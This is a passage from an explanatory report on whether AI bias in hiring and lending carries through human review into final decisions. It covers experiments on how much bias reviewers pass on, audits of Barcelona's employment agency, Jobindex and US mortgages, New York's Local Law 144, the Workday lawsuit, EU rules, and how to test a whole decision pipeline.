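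The Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded from this that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. The experiment supports that conclusion for brief choices between short profiles. It doesn't show whether the warning helped, because nobody used the generic AI without it. In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, the professionals said they wanted clearer guidance on when to override an AI and would put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness.

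People can also apply unbiased advice unequally. In Jung (2025), *Generous to Men or Harsh to Women?*, 720 loan officers in Egypt reviewed past small-business loan applications under randomly assigned male or female names. Without AI, they approved the same application 6.2 per cent more often under a man's name. The gap was 14.7 per cent for loans the borrower later failed to repay and only 1.2 per cent for those the borrower repaid, so officers were mainly being generous to weak male applicants.

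In a second round, some officers received recommendations from GPT-4o, with two reasons for each, and some of them could also question the chatbot. Both groups judged loans better than officers without AI. But when the chatbot wrongly recommended approving a loan that had gone bad, officers who could question it followed the advice more often under a man's name, and asked more questions and expressed more disagreement under a woman's name. Officers who could only read the recommendations did not show this pattern.

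The chatbot made the same recommendations for both names, so the recommendation gap was zero and pass-through can't be calculated. The measure misses any bias people add by scrutinising some applicants more closely than others. To detect this bias, an auditor would have to compare how often reviewers override the same advice for each group.

Review can also help. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, found more gender-balanced candidate lists in a Danish job portal's records when recruiters reviewed the AI's suggestions, though the recruiters chose which suggestions to review.

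### What raises or lowers pass-through

People are less likely to correct an AI when doing so takes extra work. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people checked greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. When participants also had to supply the correct figure for each error they flagged, they accepted more wrong figures. The task did not involve hiring, but many organisations require staff to give a reason for overriding a system and no reason for agreeing with it. That requirement would probably raise pass-through. Asking for a reason either way would at least remove the difference in effort.

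Beck and colleagues also found that people who were sceptical of AI caught more errors. This is a correlation, since researchers can't randomly assign scepticism. In the hiring study by Wilson and colleagues, participants who doubted the recommendations they received still shifted towards them.

Professional experience seems to offer limited protection against biased recommendations. In the emergency-call experiment, biased instructions affected clinicians about as much as non-experts. Kaya and Bogers describe a study by Dell'Acqua in which experienced recruiters did worse than inexperienced ones when they had a higher-quality AI, apparently because they stopped paying attention. Improving a model's accuracy could therefore allow more of its remaining bias to affect people's decisions.

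The evidence on performance pay is mixed. In the first round of Jung's study, which did not use AI, higher performance pay closed the gender gap in loan officers' decisions and made them spend longer on each application. Feedback on an implicit association test alone did not close the gap. Bonuses had no consistent effect on Beck's participants, and the European professionals followed biased grades even though their pay depended on results. None of these studies randomly varied pay while people were using biased advice about applicants.

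Other conditions plausibly affect pass-through, but these experiments did not test them. Pass-through should be lower when candidates clearly differ in quality, when reviewers have time to read the full file, and when they record their own judgement before seeing the recommendation. The shopping experiment gives some support to the last of these, since AI summaries had less influence after people had read the reviews. Pass-through should be higher when reviewers handle hundreds of applications under a quota, or never learn how the people they rejected would have done.

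Lenders may also be able to focus human effort on the cases where it helps most. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes a lending field experiment in which structured disagreement between people and an algorithm reduced wrongful rejections without significantly increasing risky approvals. The improvement came from correcting cases where they disagreed. Fewer wrongful rejections would narrow the gap between groups only if the group that the algorithm disadvantaged benefited more from the corrections.

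## What do real hiring and lending pipelines show?

Researchers who plant a bias in a recommendation know what reviewers are responding to, but those who study records from real hiring and lending have to work out why some applicants got through and others didn't. In US mortgage lending, differences in credit records and other measured risks account for most of the gap in denials between Black and white applicants. In Barcelona and Denmark, recruiters picked women less often than men, but the records aren't enough to separate bias from differences in qualifications. None of these studies traces bias in a language model's text through to a hiring or lending decision.

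### A public employment agency in Barcelona

Barcelona Activa, the city's economic development agency, finds candidates for employers with vacancies. Galdón-Clavell (2026), in *Applied and Filtered*, audited about 497,000 of its records from September 2017 to September 2022. Each record pairs one candidate with one vacancy, so the same person can appear many times. The process had seven stages:

1. An employer submits a vacancy.
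2. The agency assigns it to an analyst.
3. The analyst turns the employer's requirements into filters and search terms.
4. The analyst searches TalentClue, a commercial recruitment platform.
5. TalentClue returns the profiles that match.
6. The analyst reviews them and draws up a shortlist.
7. The employer interviews people from the shortlist and makes the final choice.

Women made up 51.5 per cent of registered candidates and 49.8 per cent of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. Those shares imply an impact ratio for women of:

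(49.8 ÷ 51.5) ÷ (50.2 ÷ 48.5) ≈ 0.93

Shortlisting was less even, as the table shows.

| Type of vacancy | Women shortlisted (%) | Men shortlisted (%) | Women's rate ÷ men's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary under €15,000 | 9.53 | 9.44 | 1.010 |
| Salary €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.43 | 9.45 | 0.786 |
| Salary over €24,000 | 6.74 | 8.12 | 0.829 |
| Part-time | 12.12 | 11.74 | 1.032 |
| Full-time | 9.00 | 11.87 | 0.758 |

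Employers may have offset the shortlisting gap by choosing women more often than men, or the gap may only seem to disappear because the later records are incomplete. The agency did not systematically collect employers' decisions. Its records also show only about one in twenty shortlisted Spanish candidates reaching an employer, although the agency is supposed to send employers the whole shortlist at the seventh stage.

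Galdón-Clavell argues that an audit of overall rates would have passed this system. That is true for hiring, but an audit of overall shortlisting in 2017 would have found a gap of about 6.5 percentage points. By 2022 the gap had fallen to about 1.3 points, while the share of candidates shortlisted had halved, from about 18 to 9 per cent. The drop in shortlisting could explain part of the narrower gap, but the impact ratio also improved, from roughly 0.69 to 0.87 if the overall share in each year is midway between the two groups' rates. The five-year averages in the table therefore probably overstate the disparity at the end of the period.

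### Why the Barcelona gap is hard to explain

The records include each candidate's education level but not their skills, work experience or specific qualifications, so Galdón-Clavell could not compare equally qualified men and women. TalentClue let analysts filter candidates by sex and age, and the agency kept no record of their filters or search terms. An analyst could have excluded women from a search, which would be disparate treatment, or required experience that fewer women had, which could be disparate impact. TalentClue's own matching could also have produced the gap, but neither the agency nor the auditors had access to its logic.

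Education is one possible cause. Analysts shortlisted candidates in most of the higher education categories 40 to 42 per cent less often than high-school graduates, perhaps because many vacancies were for entry-level work. Women made up 58 to 62 per cent of several of those categories, but only 37 per cent of people with a secondary certificate. Passing over overqualified candidates would lower women's selection rate even if nobody considered sex.

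Analysts also matched women and men with different vacancies. The women's jobs had an average minimum salary of €16,492, compared with €17,639 for the men's, and the women's figure was lower in 15 of 20 sectors. An audit of only the pass rates within each vacancy would miss this disparity. Galdón-Clavell says that candidates' preferences can't explain the shortlisting gap in full-time jobs, because analysts did the matching. But candidates' stated preferences could have affected the searches, and one of the paper's charts refers to the "role applied to".

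Some of the data are too thin or inconsistent to support firm conclusions:

- **Missing gender:** Galdón-Clavell reports that 24 per cent of records lacked it, but also counts more than 240,000 entries each for men and women, which is nearly all of the 497,000. The 24 per cent may refer to candidates' profiles instead.
- **Non-binary candidates:** They had 285 entries, and analysts shortlisted about 10, compared with 34 expected at the men's rate. None went forward to an employer, but so few candidates of any kind did that this could easily be chance.
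- **Candidates from outside the EU:** The paper says that 0.077 per cent of this group went forward to employers and that the group numbered 242, which works out at less than one person.
- **People aged 55 and over:** They make up 15.6 per cent of the city's workforce but are absent from the records, either because the service did not reach them or because someone removed them from the data.

The audit does not show that TalentClue used a language model, and the records end before ChatGPT's release. Galdón-Clavell works for the auditing firm Eticas.ai, which could benefit from the paper's recommendation that employers monitor such systems continuously with help from outside evaluators.

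### Recruiters with and without recommendations

Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, has records of which candidates its software recommended and which ones its recruiters contacted. The recruiters search more than 180,000 CVs for people to approach about a vacancy. Since 2023, the software has first shown them 100 recommended candidates, which they can ignore. Kaya, who works for Jobindex, and Bogers studied 58,765 jobs from April 2023 to July 2025. Recruiters looked at the recommendations for 37,070 of these jobs and skipped them for the other 21,695.

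The software reads the text of a CV and a job advert together and predicts how well they match. Jobindex trained it on candidates' responses to earlier approaches. Kaya and Bogers don't name the underlying model. Recruiters don't see names, photos or gender in the search results. To measure gender gaps, the researchers used the gender candidates stated at registration or inferred it from their first names, which left 22.6 per cent unknown.

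Their measure is the share of available women whom recruiters contacted, divided by the share of available men.

| Candidates | Women's rate ÷ men's rate |
|---|---|
| Software's top choices, as many as recruiters contacted | 0.699 |
| Contacted when recruiters skipped the recommendations | 0.813 |
| Contacted when recruiters looked at the recommendations | 0.854 |
| – from the recommended list | 0.791 |
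| – from their own searches afterwards | 0.876 |

Kaya and Bogers conclude that people and software together produced the fairest lists. The averages in the table put the advantage over recruiters working alone at 0.041. (The paper's text gives 0.063, which is the difference for candidates whom recruiters found in their own searches after looking at the list.)

But recruiters chose when to look at the recommendations, partly based on a job's difficulty and industry. For the jobs where they looked, the software's top choices were already more balanced, at 0.710 compared with 0.699 for all jobs. Given the number of jobs in each group, this implies roughly 0.68 for the jobs where they didn't look. The software's top choices therefore differed by about 0.03 between the two groups before any recruiter acted, so the kind of job could explain most of the apparent benefit.

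A comparison within the same jobs gives firmer evidence that recruiters shifted the results towards women. Where they looked at the recommendations, the ratio was 0.659 for the full list of 100 and 0.791 for the people they contacted from it:

0.791 ÷ 0.659 ≈ 1.20

Recruiters were about 20 per cent more likely to contact a woman on the list than a man. Kaya and Bogers suggest that recruiters may have wanted a more diverse shortlist, although the screen hid gender. Another possibility is that the software overrated some of the men, and recruiters turned them down on merit. The study has no independent measure of who was suitable, so it can't show which explanation is right.

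Part of the remaining gap may come from the mix of jobs on offer. The measure compares women and men across the whole CV database, so a month with many vacancies for electricians would lower the ratio even if recruiters treated everyone alike. Occupation probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because recruiters contacted women at a lower rate than men in about 85 per cent of the 87 job categories. The ratio was 0.59 for electricians and 0.87 for nurses and midwives, but 1.39 for executives and board members. These comparisons don't account for differences in qualifications within a category.

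Jobindex never retrained the software during the 27 months, yet the ratio for its top choices rose by about 0.002 a month. Kaya and Bogers think the mix of CVs in the database had changed.

The records don't cover hiring outcomes, which Jobindex doesn't know. About 15 per cent of the people recruiters contacted replied positively.

### Race-blind recommendations in mortgage lending

Mortgage records include the lender's decision and much more about each applicant. Bhutta and colleagues used confidential records of nearly 9 million US applications from 2018 and 2019. The lender first enters an application into an automated underwriting system, which estimates the risk of default and checks the loan against the rules of a government-backed programme. Fair-lending rules bar these systems from using race, ethnicity or neighbourhood. The lender's underwriter then checks the documents and makes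 the decision, and can overrule the system's recommendation in either direction.

Swapping applicants' names would not change such a system's recommendations. Yet the systems did not recommend approval for about 14 per cent of Black applicants, compared with 5 per cent of white applicants. Black applicants had an average credit score of 685, compared with 726 for white applicants, and tended to have heavier debts and smaller deposits. Lenders ultimately denied 18 per cent of Black applicants and 8 per cent of white applicants.

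To separate these differences in risk from lenders' discretion, Bhutta and colleagues compared increasingly similar applicants. The table shows the gap in denial rates between each group and white applicants, in percentage points. The last row shows the gap in the automated recommendations after similar adjustments.

| Comparison | Black applicants | Hispanic applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
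| All applicants | 9.1 | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| Same automated recommendation | 4.3 | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| Also similar credit, debts, deposit, income, loan, lender and county | 2.0 | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| Automated recommendation, with similar measured risk | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.2 |

Comparing applicants with the same recommendation removes about half of the gap between Black and white applicants. Accounting for the other details as well leaves a gap of 2.0 points, roughly a fifth of the original. The gap for Asian applicants doesn't shrink, so their credit records don't explain it.

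The last row tests whether the researchers' data included everything the software used. The software isn't given applicants' race, so if the data were complete, Black and white applicants with the same measured risk would get the same recommendations. Instead, Black applicants were 1.5 points less likely to be recommended for approval. They must therefore have differed from white applicants, on average, in something the software used but the researchers couldn't see, such as savings. The same hidden differences could explain some of the lenders' 2.0-point gap, but subtracting 1.5 from 2.0 wouldn't show how much, because the lenders' gap already compares applicants with the same recommendation.

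### What remains after the adjustments

Bhutta and colleagues then measured how strict each lender was, based on how often it denied white applicants with similar measured risk. The strictest third of lenders denied Black applicants 3.8 points more often than similar white applicants. At the least strict third, the gap was 0.7 points. The researchers attribute this to strict lenders setting higher standards for everyone on things like savings, which Black applicants miss more often. Borrowers at stricter lenders also fell behind on payments less often, which suggests that the standards tracked risk.

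That pattern is also consistent with some discrimination. Suppose every lender is 25 per cent more likely to deny a Black applicant than a similar white one. A lender that denies 4 per cent of white applicants would deny 5 per cent of similar Black applicants, a gap of 1 percentage point. A stricter lender with the same relative bias that denies 16 per cent of white applicants would deny 20 per cent of similar Black applicants, a gap of 4 points.

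The gap appeared whichever way lenders overruled the software. Lenders denied Black applicants 1.8 percentage points more often than similar white applicants when the software had recommended approval, and 3.0 points more often when it had not. White applicants were therefore more likely to be approved without the software's recommendation. The gap was about twice as large at lenders that handle more of the process online as at other lenders, whereas the researchers would expect it to be smaller there if face-to-face prejudice were the cause.

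Lenders often attributed the extra denials to incomplete applications or to information they could not verify. But an application may be incomplete because the lender gave the applicant less help. In a survey of people who had obtained mortgages, Black borrowers were 9.6 percentage points more likely than similar white borrowers to say they had redone paperwork because of processing delays. Worse service of this kind could lead to a denial that appears justified by the application file. The main analysis also leaves out people who withdrew or never finished an application.

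Bhutta and colleagues conclude that discrimination by lenders accounts for less than the remaining 1 to 2 points. This conclusion covers only disparate treatment at the point of decision. They did not test whether all of the lenders' standards were justified, and they note that earlier discrimination, for example at work, may have contributed to the differences in credit records.

### Field experiments with AI scores

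Randomly varying what applicants or evaluators see can establish causes that ordinary records can't. *Does Artificial Intelligence Help or Hurt Gender Diversity?* (Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci, 2024) reports two field experiments in technology recruitment. Evaluators rated women lower than men when they had no AI scores, and showing them the scores closed that gap. Advice also changed people's judgements in many laboratory experiments, but here it reduced a disparity. Using AI also narrowed the gender gap in who completed an application. The researchers estimate that the tool would have to be substantially biased against women before it left fewer women among potential hires than recruitment without AI.

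Three of the same researchers took part in a later experiment on recorded interviews, *A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026). The team advertised three technology jobs in the United States and received 3,296 applications. They randomly assigned applicants to record answers on their own, attend a live online interview, or confirm that they were still interested. The completion rates were 40, 68 and 85 per cent respectively. Women were 5.1 percentage points less likely than men to complete the recorded interview, so the format changed who was in the pool before anyone scored an answer.

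An AI tool and professional recruiters then scored the same 1,019 interviews separately. The tool analyses transcripts using RoBERTa, an older kind of language model that doesn't hold a conversation. On average, it scored women 0.25 standard deviations higher than men. The recruiters scored women 0.11 standard deviations lower, though that difference could be due to chance.

The researchers simulated two shortlists, one of the top quarter of candidates by AI score and one of the top quarter by recruiter score. Men made up 59 per cent of the people interviewed, 48.1 per cent of the AI shortlist and 62.9 per cent of the recruiters' shortlist. Those shares imply that the AI scores would select men at about 0.64 times the rate for women, and the recruiters' scores would select women at about 0.85 times the rate for men. Neither of these impact ratios establishes bias. The women may have given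 better answers, or the tool may favour a way of speaking more common among women.

A year later, the researchers looked up applicants on LinkedIn and found about 80 per cent of them. Applicants with an AI score one standard deviation higher were 7.2 percentage points more likely to have a new job or role, compared with 3.9 points for the recruiters' score. This is some evidence that the AI scores reflected ability, but they explained only 2 per cent of the variation in who found a new job or role. More than 60 per cent of Fortune 100 companies used the same interview platform, so some applicants may have found work partly because the same tool scored them highly elsewhere.

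Newer systems can also conduct the interview. Avery and colleagues describe two 2025 experiments in which an AI agent interviewed applicants and people evaluated them later. Jabarian and Henkel compared applicants interviewed by AI with applicants interviewed by a person, while Aka and colleagues compared applicants interviewed by AI with applicants who had no interview. Both experiments test the effect of using an AI interviewer, not the effect of a model treating otherwise identical applicants differently.

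### How far each study follows an applicant

The table shows which parts of a pipeline each study observed.

| Study | Software's output | People's choices | Final outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Galdón-Clavell | Not separately | Shortlists | Incomplete hiring records |
| Kaya and Bogers | Recommended candidates | Candidates contacted | None |
| Bhutta and colleagues | Automated recommendations | Approvals and denials | The same decisions |
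| Avery and colleagues (2024) | AI scores | Evaluators' assessments | Potential hires only |
| Avery and colleagues (2026) | AI scores | Separate scores, made without seeing the AI's | Jobs and roles a year later |

The mortgage study covers the whole decision, but its software is a conventional risk model that does not take race as an input. The 2026 interview experiment includes a language model and data on real careers, but its recruiters never saw the model's scores. At Jobindex, recruiters could see what a text-reading model recommended, but nobody tested how the model would have ranked the same CV if the candidate's gender were different.

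Multiplying a score gap from a name-swap audit by the pass-through from an experiment on reviewers may not reliably make up for the missing evidence, because the two numbers would come from different models, applicants and reviewers. A pass-through measured with a severe planted bias also may not hold for a model whose scores differ by a fraction of a point.

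## What do the law and mandatory audits require, and what do they miss?

The main laws on automated hiring and lending do not require a name-swap audit. New York City makes employers publish impact ratios for some hiring tools, US discrimination law concerns what happened to applicants, and US credit law makes lenders give reasons for a refusal. The European Union has rules on how companies build and supervise such systems, but has postponed them to December 2027. In the best-known US lawsuit over hiring software, against the vendor Workday, the court has issued several rulings but has not decided whether Workday's tools discriminate.

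### New York City measures the tool's output

New York City's Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023. It bars employers from using an "automated employment decision tool" for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law and sets out the details in its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023).

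The law covers a tool if it produces a "simplified output", such as a score, ranking or recommendation, and the employer relies on that output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. It therefore doesn't cover a tool whose score a recruiter weighs the same as everything else. Yet in the European Commission's experiment, grades biased professionals' choices even when the professionals followed them only weakly. The law may also not cover a model that only summarises résumés, because the rules define a simplified output as a prediction or classification. Software that searches a database for people to approach may be excluded too, because a "candidate" is someone who has applied for a specific job.

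If a tool selects people, the auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race and for each combination of the two. The selection rate can be the share of applicants who got an interview after the employer used the tool, so it may reflect recruiters' choices as well as the software's output.

If the tool gives scores, the auditor calculates the share of each group scoring above the median for the whole sample, then divides it by the share for the highest-scoring group. This tests every tool as if the employer selected half the applicants. In the earlier example of a score gap of 0.2 standard deviations, an employer taking the top tenth would publish a ratio of 0.85, although its real ratio was 0.70. In the example where only the spread of scores differed, it would publish 1.00 instead of 0.60.

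The rules for Local Law 144 set no minimum ratio. In one of their worked examples, a tool scores applicants for "culture fit", and 25 per cent of Asian women score above the median, compared with 75 per cent of Hispanic men, a ratio of 0.33. The groups in the example are tiny, but an employer with thousands of applicants could also publish a ratio of 0.33 and keep using the tool without breaking that law. Doing so would, however, give rejected applicants a reason to sue under other laws.

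Another worked example contains a mistake. Its table by race shows 204 of 408 Hispanic applicants selected, a ratio of 0.97, but its more detailed table shows 172 of 395, a ratio of 0.84. Only the figures in the detailed table add up to the totals for men and women. The rules require publishing the counts as well as the ratios, which at least lets readers catch such errors.

### Employers decide what to publish

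The employer must post a summary of the audit on the jobs section of its website, or link to one, before it uses the tool. It also decides whether the law covers its tool. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had students check 391 employers and found audits posted by 18, or about 5 per cent. An outsider can't tell which employers the law covers, although Galdón-Clavell describes the 18 as 5 per cent of "covered employers". The other 373 may have been breaking the law, using no such tool, or using one in a way the law doesn't reach.

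Galdón-Clavell reports that 96 per cent of the posted audits showed passing impact ratios. Selective publication could produce that figure even if many tools did badly. Suppose 100 employers audit their tools, and 80 get ratios above 0.80 while 20 don't. If half of the 80 post their results but only one of the 20 does, readers will find 41 audits, of which 98 per cent pass. Collecting more public audits doesn't solve this. Even the 116 that Gerchick and colleagues analysed in *Auditing the audits* (2025) can't represent the employers that posted nothing.

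The city has done little to find those employers. A December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller called its enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations where the city had found one, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), from the compliance site RiskTemplate. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the city has promised to adopt most of the audit's recommendations.

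Even a published ratio may not describe the employer that posts it. An auditor can pool records from several employers using the same tool, and any of them can rely on the result if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool before. Imagine that two employers pool their records:

| | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer A | 450 of 900 | 450 of 900 | 1.00 |
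| Employer B | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 0.50 |
| Pooled | 490 of 1,000 | 470 of 1,000 | 0.96 |

Employer B can post a ratio of 0.96. Pooling can also create a disparity that neither employer has. If A selects half of its 800 men and 200 women, and B selects a tenth of its 200 men and 800 women, each has a ratio of 1.00. Together they select 42 per cent of the men and 18 per cent of the women, a ratio of 0.43.

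Auditors have other choices that affect the result. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that they can leave out certain periods if they disclose it. They can also use test data when there are too few real records. The summary must explain how they obtained the data, but the rules don't prescribe a method. If an auditor made the test data by putting different names on the same résumés, a tool that ignored names would score 1.00, however it treated real applicants.

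### Federal agencies retreat from disparate impact

Disparate-impact law is based on outcomes, so in principle it can cover the gaps that Local Law 144 misses, but federal agencies have largely stopped enforcing it. In April 2025, Executive Order 14281 directed them to give such cases low priority, and the EEOC told its staff to close pending disparate-impact charges by the end of that September. Even before the order, the EEOC had brought no case of its own over an employer's use of AI, according to Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), although it had filed a brief supporting the applicants suing Workday. It later deleted the AI guidance it had cited in that brief, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025).

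Congress wrote disparate impact into the employment statute in 1991, so an executive order can't repeal it. The Justice Department's June 2026 opinion rejected the EEOC guidelines behind the four-fifths rule, but it can't repeal the statute either. Applicants and states can still sue. New York City modelled its audit calculations on those guidelines, but the formulas are in the city's own rules, so they don't depend on them.

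The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, also stopped examining them for disparate impact in July 2025. That November, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed removing disparate-impact liability from its rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The Fair Housing Act also protects mortgage applicants, and the Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that it allows disparate-impact claims.

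Some states, by contrast, have tightened their rules. Since October 2025, California's employment regulations have expressly covered automated decision systems and made an employer's bias testing, or its failure to test, relevant evidence in a discrimination case. Since January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect, and from using postcodes as a proxy for protected groups. Neither set of rules requires employers to publish impact ratios. Colorado passed a broader law in 2024, covering lending as well as hiring, but in 2025 it postponed the start to 30 June 2026 amid pressure to rewrite it. The version in force may therefore differ from the one passed in 2024.

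### What the courts have decided about Workday

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued Workday in February 2023. He alleges that employers using Workday's software rejected him for more than 100 jobs, sometimes within an hour and outside business hours. In July 2024 the court dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but let the disparate-impact claims proceed, according to Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, a summary of the court record. Given the number and timing of the rejections, the judge found it plausible that software had rejected him automatically for something other than his qualifications.

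"Plausible" is a low bar. On a motion to dismiss, a court assumes everything in the complaint is true and asks whether the plaintiff would then have a legal claim, as the employment lawyer Bussing explains in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*. The court in *Mobley* has not decided whether the allegations are true.

The same applies to the ruling of 22 June 2026, in which Judge Rita Lin allowed claims under California law to proceed even for applicants who live and applied outside the state, because Workday allegedly runs its screening from its California headquarters. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that Lin also allowed a claim that the software can screen people out over signs of illness, such as medical leave. Lin dismissed a claim about discrimination against Asian Americans because the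 plaintiffs had added it without permission, so the dismissal did not decide whether the claim was true.

In July, Judge Lin refused to let Workday immediately appeal an earlier ruling that job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under federal age discrimination law, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. In September, the plaintiffs asked to represent nationwide classes of applicants. On 10 November, Workday opposed that request and asked the court to break up the group of more than 15,000 people who have joined the age claim. The hearing is on 9 March 2027.

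Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises Workday's arguments that employers make the decisions and that there is no evidence its AI features ever scored most of the people who joined the case. Workday also says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data didn't include it, and declined to give an opinion on causation. Workday points out that the plaintiffs describe the same rejections and unanswered applications from 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed features as from nearly 500 that had not. This is weak evidence, because people who join a lawsuit over being rejected will mostly describe rejections, whichever features an employer used. A useful comparison would need the selection rates of all applicants at both kinds of employer.

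Those data are hard to get. In May 2026 a magistrate judge declined to order Workday to hand over its customers' applicant records, because Workday had no legal right to demand them from the customers. The judge also ruled that attorney-client privilege protects Workday's own bias tests, because its lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood) advises companies to structure their testing this way. Workday can therefore tell the public that it tests its products "rigorously" (quoted in Sellers 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*) without showing the plaintiffs the results.

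Sellers also reports that employers rejected about 1.1 billion applications using Workday's software. That figure doesn't show how many of those applications an AI feature scored or how many it caused an employer to reject.

### Reasons for a decision

Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses an applicant must give the specific main reasons or tell the applicant how to ask for them. A model that lists "Other", as one did in the audit by Agarwal and colleagues, doesn't give the lender a reason it can use. Even a specific reason reveals little about bias, because "Debts too high" may be equally true of a rejected Black applicant and an approved white applicant. The model's explanation may not reveal bias either, since a model can change its decision with the candidate's identity and never mention race or gender, as Claude 4 Sonnet did.

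Job applicants in the United States have no general right to be told why an employer rejected them. A proposed class action against the hiring platform Eightfold seeks part of such a right under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which governs background checks. The plaintiffs allege that Eightfold evaluates applicants using data they can't see or dispute (Rumage, 2026, *These Job Seekers Say AI Unfairly Blocked Them From Work*). If the plaintiffs win, applicants could correct a wrong job title, but they wouldn't learn how the software treated anyone else.

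### The EU's postponed duties

The EU's AI Act classes systems used in recruitment and in judging people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Companies will have to manage the risks, provide for human oversight and monitor the systems in use. Under amendments agreed in May 2026, they have until 2 December 2027 to comply, as Galdón-Clavell confirms. EU equality law already prohibits indirect discrimination, its version of disparate impact, but sets no numerical threshold like the four-fifths rule.

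Continuous monitoring could catch changes that New York's yearly audit would miss, if companies monitor outcomes as well as the software. Human oversight is a less certain safeguard because reviewers in experiments often followed biased recommendations.

### A name-swap result as evidence

Suppose a rejected applicant gets access to the employer's screening tool and resubmits her own file under a man's name. Her score rises from 3.9 to 4.1 every time she repeats the test, and the employer's cut-off was 4. This would be strong evidence of disparate treatment, because her qualifications were the same. She would still have to show that the employer used the same model and instructions when it rejected her, and that it applied the cut-off. The employer might argue that it never meant the software to consider sex. That argument would be much weaker if the employer had known about the result and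 kept using the tool.

A smaller effect could also matter, because under the federal employment statute an applicant can win by showing that sex was a motivating factor, even if there were others. But if the employer proves that it would have rejected her anyway, she can't get damages or the job.

Few applicants will have that kind of access. They are more likely to have a published audit of a general-purpose model, done with different résumés and instructions and perhaps on an older version of the model. The audit can help justify a demand for the employer's records, but it can't show what happened to a particular applicant.

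In a disparate-impact case, the plaintiff must identify a practice and show that it caused a disparity among real applicants. The employer can then defend the practice as job-related and necessary, and the plaintiff can respond that a less discriminatory alternative would have worked as well. A name-swap test can help show causation if the tool's response to names could explain part of the gap, and it can support an alternative such as hiding names or using another model. But it can't establish the disparity, because it doesn't measure whom the employer selected. A test that finds no difference between names doesn't clear the employer either, because the tool could still cause a disparity by applying an unjustified experience requirement to everyone.

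The signal in dispute may be a college or a medical leave rather than a name. Mobley's résumé lists Morehouse College, a historically Black college, and the plaintiffs argue that this could have indicated his race, according to Dayton's BIN 1340's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). A test that changed only his name would leave that signal in place. For the disability claim, a tester would have to remove the medical leave from a résumé and see whether the score changed. The employer could then argue that the edit also changed the applicant's work experience.

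## How can a whole decision pipeline be tested?

An employer or lender can measure how much a model's bias changes hiring or lending decisions by varying the applicant's name and the model's advice separately and recording what reviewers do. The main obstacle is the sample size required. About 1,100 pairs of applications are enough to detect a two-point gap in a model's answers, but detecting the smaller gap that reaches the final decision can require more than 100,000 human decisions.

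### From the first stage to the outcome

A complete test has five steps:

1. Map the stages. List every point at which a person or program can remove, rank or describe an applicant, including the choice of where to advertise.
2. Record the inputs and decisions at each stage. Keep the exact text the model received, its instructions and version, its output, what the reviewer saw and what the reviewer decided. Galdón-Clavell couldn't explain the shortlisting gap in Barcelona partly because the agency had kept no record of analysts' filters.
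3. Audit the model in the form the employer uses, with the same instructions, job description and cut-off. Karvonen and Marks found gaps with realistic details that were small or absent without them.
4. Randomise what reviewers see.
5. Follow applicants to the outcome, such as a job offer or a repaid loan.

In *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment*, Aka, Palikot and colleagues (2025) took most of these steps on a recruitment platform. They mapped four stages: the application, an interview conducted by a language model, a recruiter's shortlist and a final interview with a hiring manager. In one experiment, 1,108 applicants completed the AI interview. The researchers randomly assigned each applicant to a recruiter who saw a report on that interview or to one who saw only the résumé and a résumé score. The hiring manager didn't know which kind of recruiter had chosen each finalist.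 Of the finalists chosen with the report, 46 per cent passed the final interview, compared with 29 per cent of the others, though the margin of error is wide.

In the other experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 34,493 applicants to the usual process or to one that began with the AI interview. About 75 per cent of those invited to the interview never completed it. A test that began with the recruiter's review would have missed these applicants and any disparity between groups in dropout rates. Five months later, the researchers checked applicants' LinkedIn profiles for new jobs.

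Two of the four authors have positions at the company that runs the platform. The experiments tested whether the report helps recruiters find better candidates, so they did not vary names. But an employer could use the same design to compare how many people from each group reach each stage.

*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment, recommends also recording how long reviewers take, how often they correct the model, and how serious the remaining errors are. It proposes comparing people who work alone, people who see only a prediction, and people who see a prediction with reasons linked to evidence in the file.

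### Varying the name and the advice

A factorial experiment varies two or more things independently, so that every combination occurs. To test a hiring process, researchers could prepare each file under a man's name and a woman's name, then randomly show reviewers no advice, a recommendation to interview or a recommendation not to. Suppose reviewers select these percentages:

| Advice shown | Man's name (%) | Woman's name (%) | Gap (points) |
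|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 47 | 3 |
| "Interview" | 70 | 67 | 3 |
| "Do not interview" | 30 | 27 | 3 |

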